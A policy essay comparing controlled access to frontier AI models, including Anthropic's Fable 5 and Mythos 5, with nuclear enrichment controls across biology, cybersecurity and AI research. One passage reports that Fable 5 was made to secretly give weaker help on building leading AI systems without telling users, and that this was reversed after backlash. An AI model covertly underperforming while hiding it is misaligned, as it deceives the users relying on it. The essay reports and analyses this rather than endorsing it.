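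Events in June 2026 showed how much users' access to a model can depend on decisions by its developer and the US government. Three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disabled both for every user. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic said it had no choice but to shut out everyone. Two weeks later, the government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026).

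A power company whose fuel supplier stops deliveries can keep its reactor running on the fuel already inside, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to the models the same night. They could still use its older models, but a hospital or ministry that had built its work around the newest one had no copy to keep running.

The supplier also sees how customers use its model. By default, Anthropic keeps requests and answers for 30 days to check for misuse. It is introducing a system that keeps the data and runs automated monitoring on the customer's infrastructure, with the customer normally doing any human review. Goldston and colleagues proposed a similar compromise for the instruments in enrichment plants.

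### Biology, cybersecurity and AI research

How much a developer can withhold depends on how closely the dangerous skill is bound up with useful ones.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the dangerous skill draws on | Specialised facts, many of them about pathogens | General skill with software | Programming, mathematics and experiments |
| Who needs it for peaceful work | Mostly life scientists | Anyone who writes or maintains software | AI developers and many scientists |
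| Effect of filtering training data | Strong in small models | Unlikely to remove the skill without harming programming | Likely to harm programming and science |
| Where Anthropic draws the line for the public | Before research and development in the life sciences | Between finding flaws and exploiting them | No restricted programme comparable to the other two |

Biology is the AI skill closest to enrichment. A lawyer or a programmer loses almost nothing if a model knows little virology, just as most power companies lose little by not owning centrifuges. The line is harder to draw for biologists, because making a vaccine and making a weapon require overlapping knowledge. Anthropic has responded by restricting far more than weapons. It says its newer filters interrupt harmless questions about medicine and basic biology 85 percent less often than the first ones, but the public version still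 sends requests about life-science research and development to weaker models.

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers both begin by finding a flaw. Anthropic says that the abilities that help a security team fix a vulnerability can also help someone else exploit it. At first, its public models blocked most such work. Since September, Anthropic has let Fable search for flaws in source code, but not write the programs that exploit them. This helps defenders but does not fully stop attackers, who could find a flaw with Fable and exploit it with an open model such as GLM-5.3.

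Roland and colleagues built a removable module for cybersecurity, but their result is weak evidence that the skill can be separated from the rest of a model. They trained the module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar text, while the shared core learned from ordinary computer code. Removing the module may therefore have removed knowledge of the literature but left much of the ability to find mistakes in a program. They acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when two skills overlap heavily.

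In cybersecurity, developers may find it easier to control when a skill is released and who gets it than to control the skill itself. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Anthropic first gave the technology to a few defenders, later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and released a restricted public version less than three months after the first announcement.

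Automated AI research is the hardest of the three to separate. A model that can improve other models could speed up every later danger, so there is a case for withholding the skill. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it tried to do so in a narrow set of cases by having the model give less effective help with building leading AI systems, without telling the user. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the reaction was so hostile that Anthropic reversed the secret part within 48 hours. It would instead openly send flagged requests to a weaker model.

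Anthropic now advertises Fable 5.2 for machine-learning experiments in which the model repeatedly tries a change and measures the result. The same skills have many other uses. Fable 5.1 trained a neural network to make a more detailed map of a third of Venus, and Mythos 5.1 rewrote the code of seven biology models to run up to two and a half times as fast. A filter would have to estimate from each request whether the user was doing scientific research or building a rival to Claude.

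Experiments on the largest models need many chips, so a government could try to limit the scale of experiments instead, but it would face all the difficulties of limiting training runs. Withholding the skill from customers would also leave much of the danger in place, because the companies best placed to automate AI research are the developers themselves. Anthropic already uses its unreleased models heavily in its own work. Nuclear suppliers likewise placed no limit on enrichment in their own countries.

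### What recipients object to

Countries that rely on a foreign AI service have the same complaint as countries that rely on foreign enrichment. Gomes argues that falling prices do not remove this dependence, because a ministry that can afford the service still has to send its data abroad and accept someone else's terms. In September 2026 only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit foreign partners as quickly as possible. A foreign bank might run the same software and face the same attackers as an American one, but it would have to wait for the better defence.

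Suppliers can answer that the wait is temporary and that few people need the restricted version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company developed Fable to release abilities at this level more broadly, and the public version does nearly everything else as well as the restricted one. This is a better offer than nuclear suppliers have usually made, since a country that was refused an enrichment plant in 1978 could not expect to buy one a few months later.

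The answer is weaker on dependence. Gomes expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more users in supervised channels, and wants an international body with a role like the IAEA's. Neither would have kept Fable running in June, because the order came from the supplier's own government. The IAEA's fuel bank offers some protection against such an order because the agency owns the uranium. A comparable reserve for AI would need a copy of the weights outside the supplier's control, which vetted access is meant to prevent.
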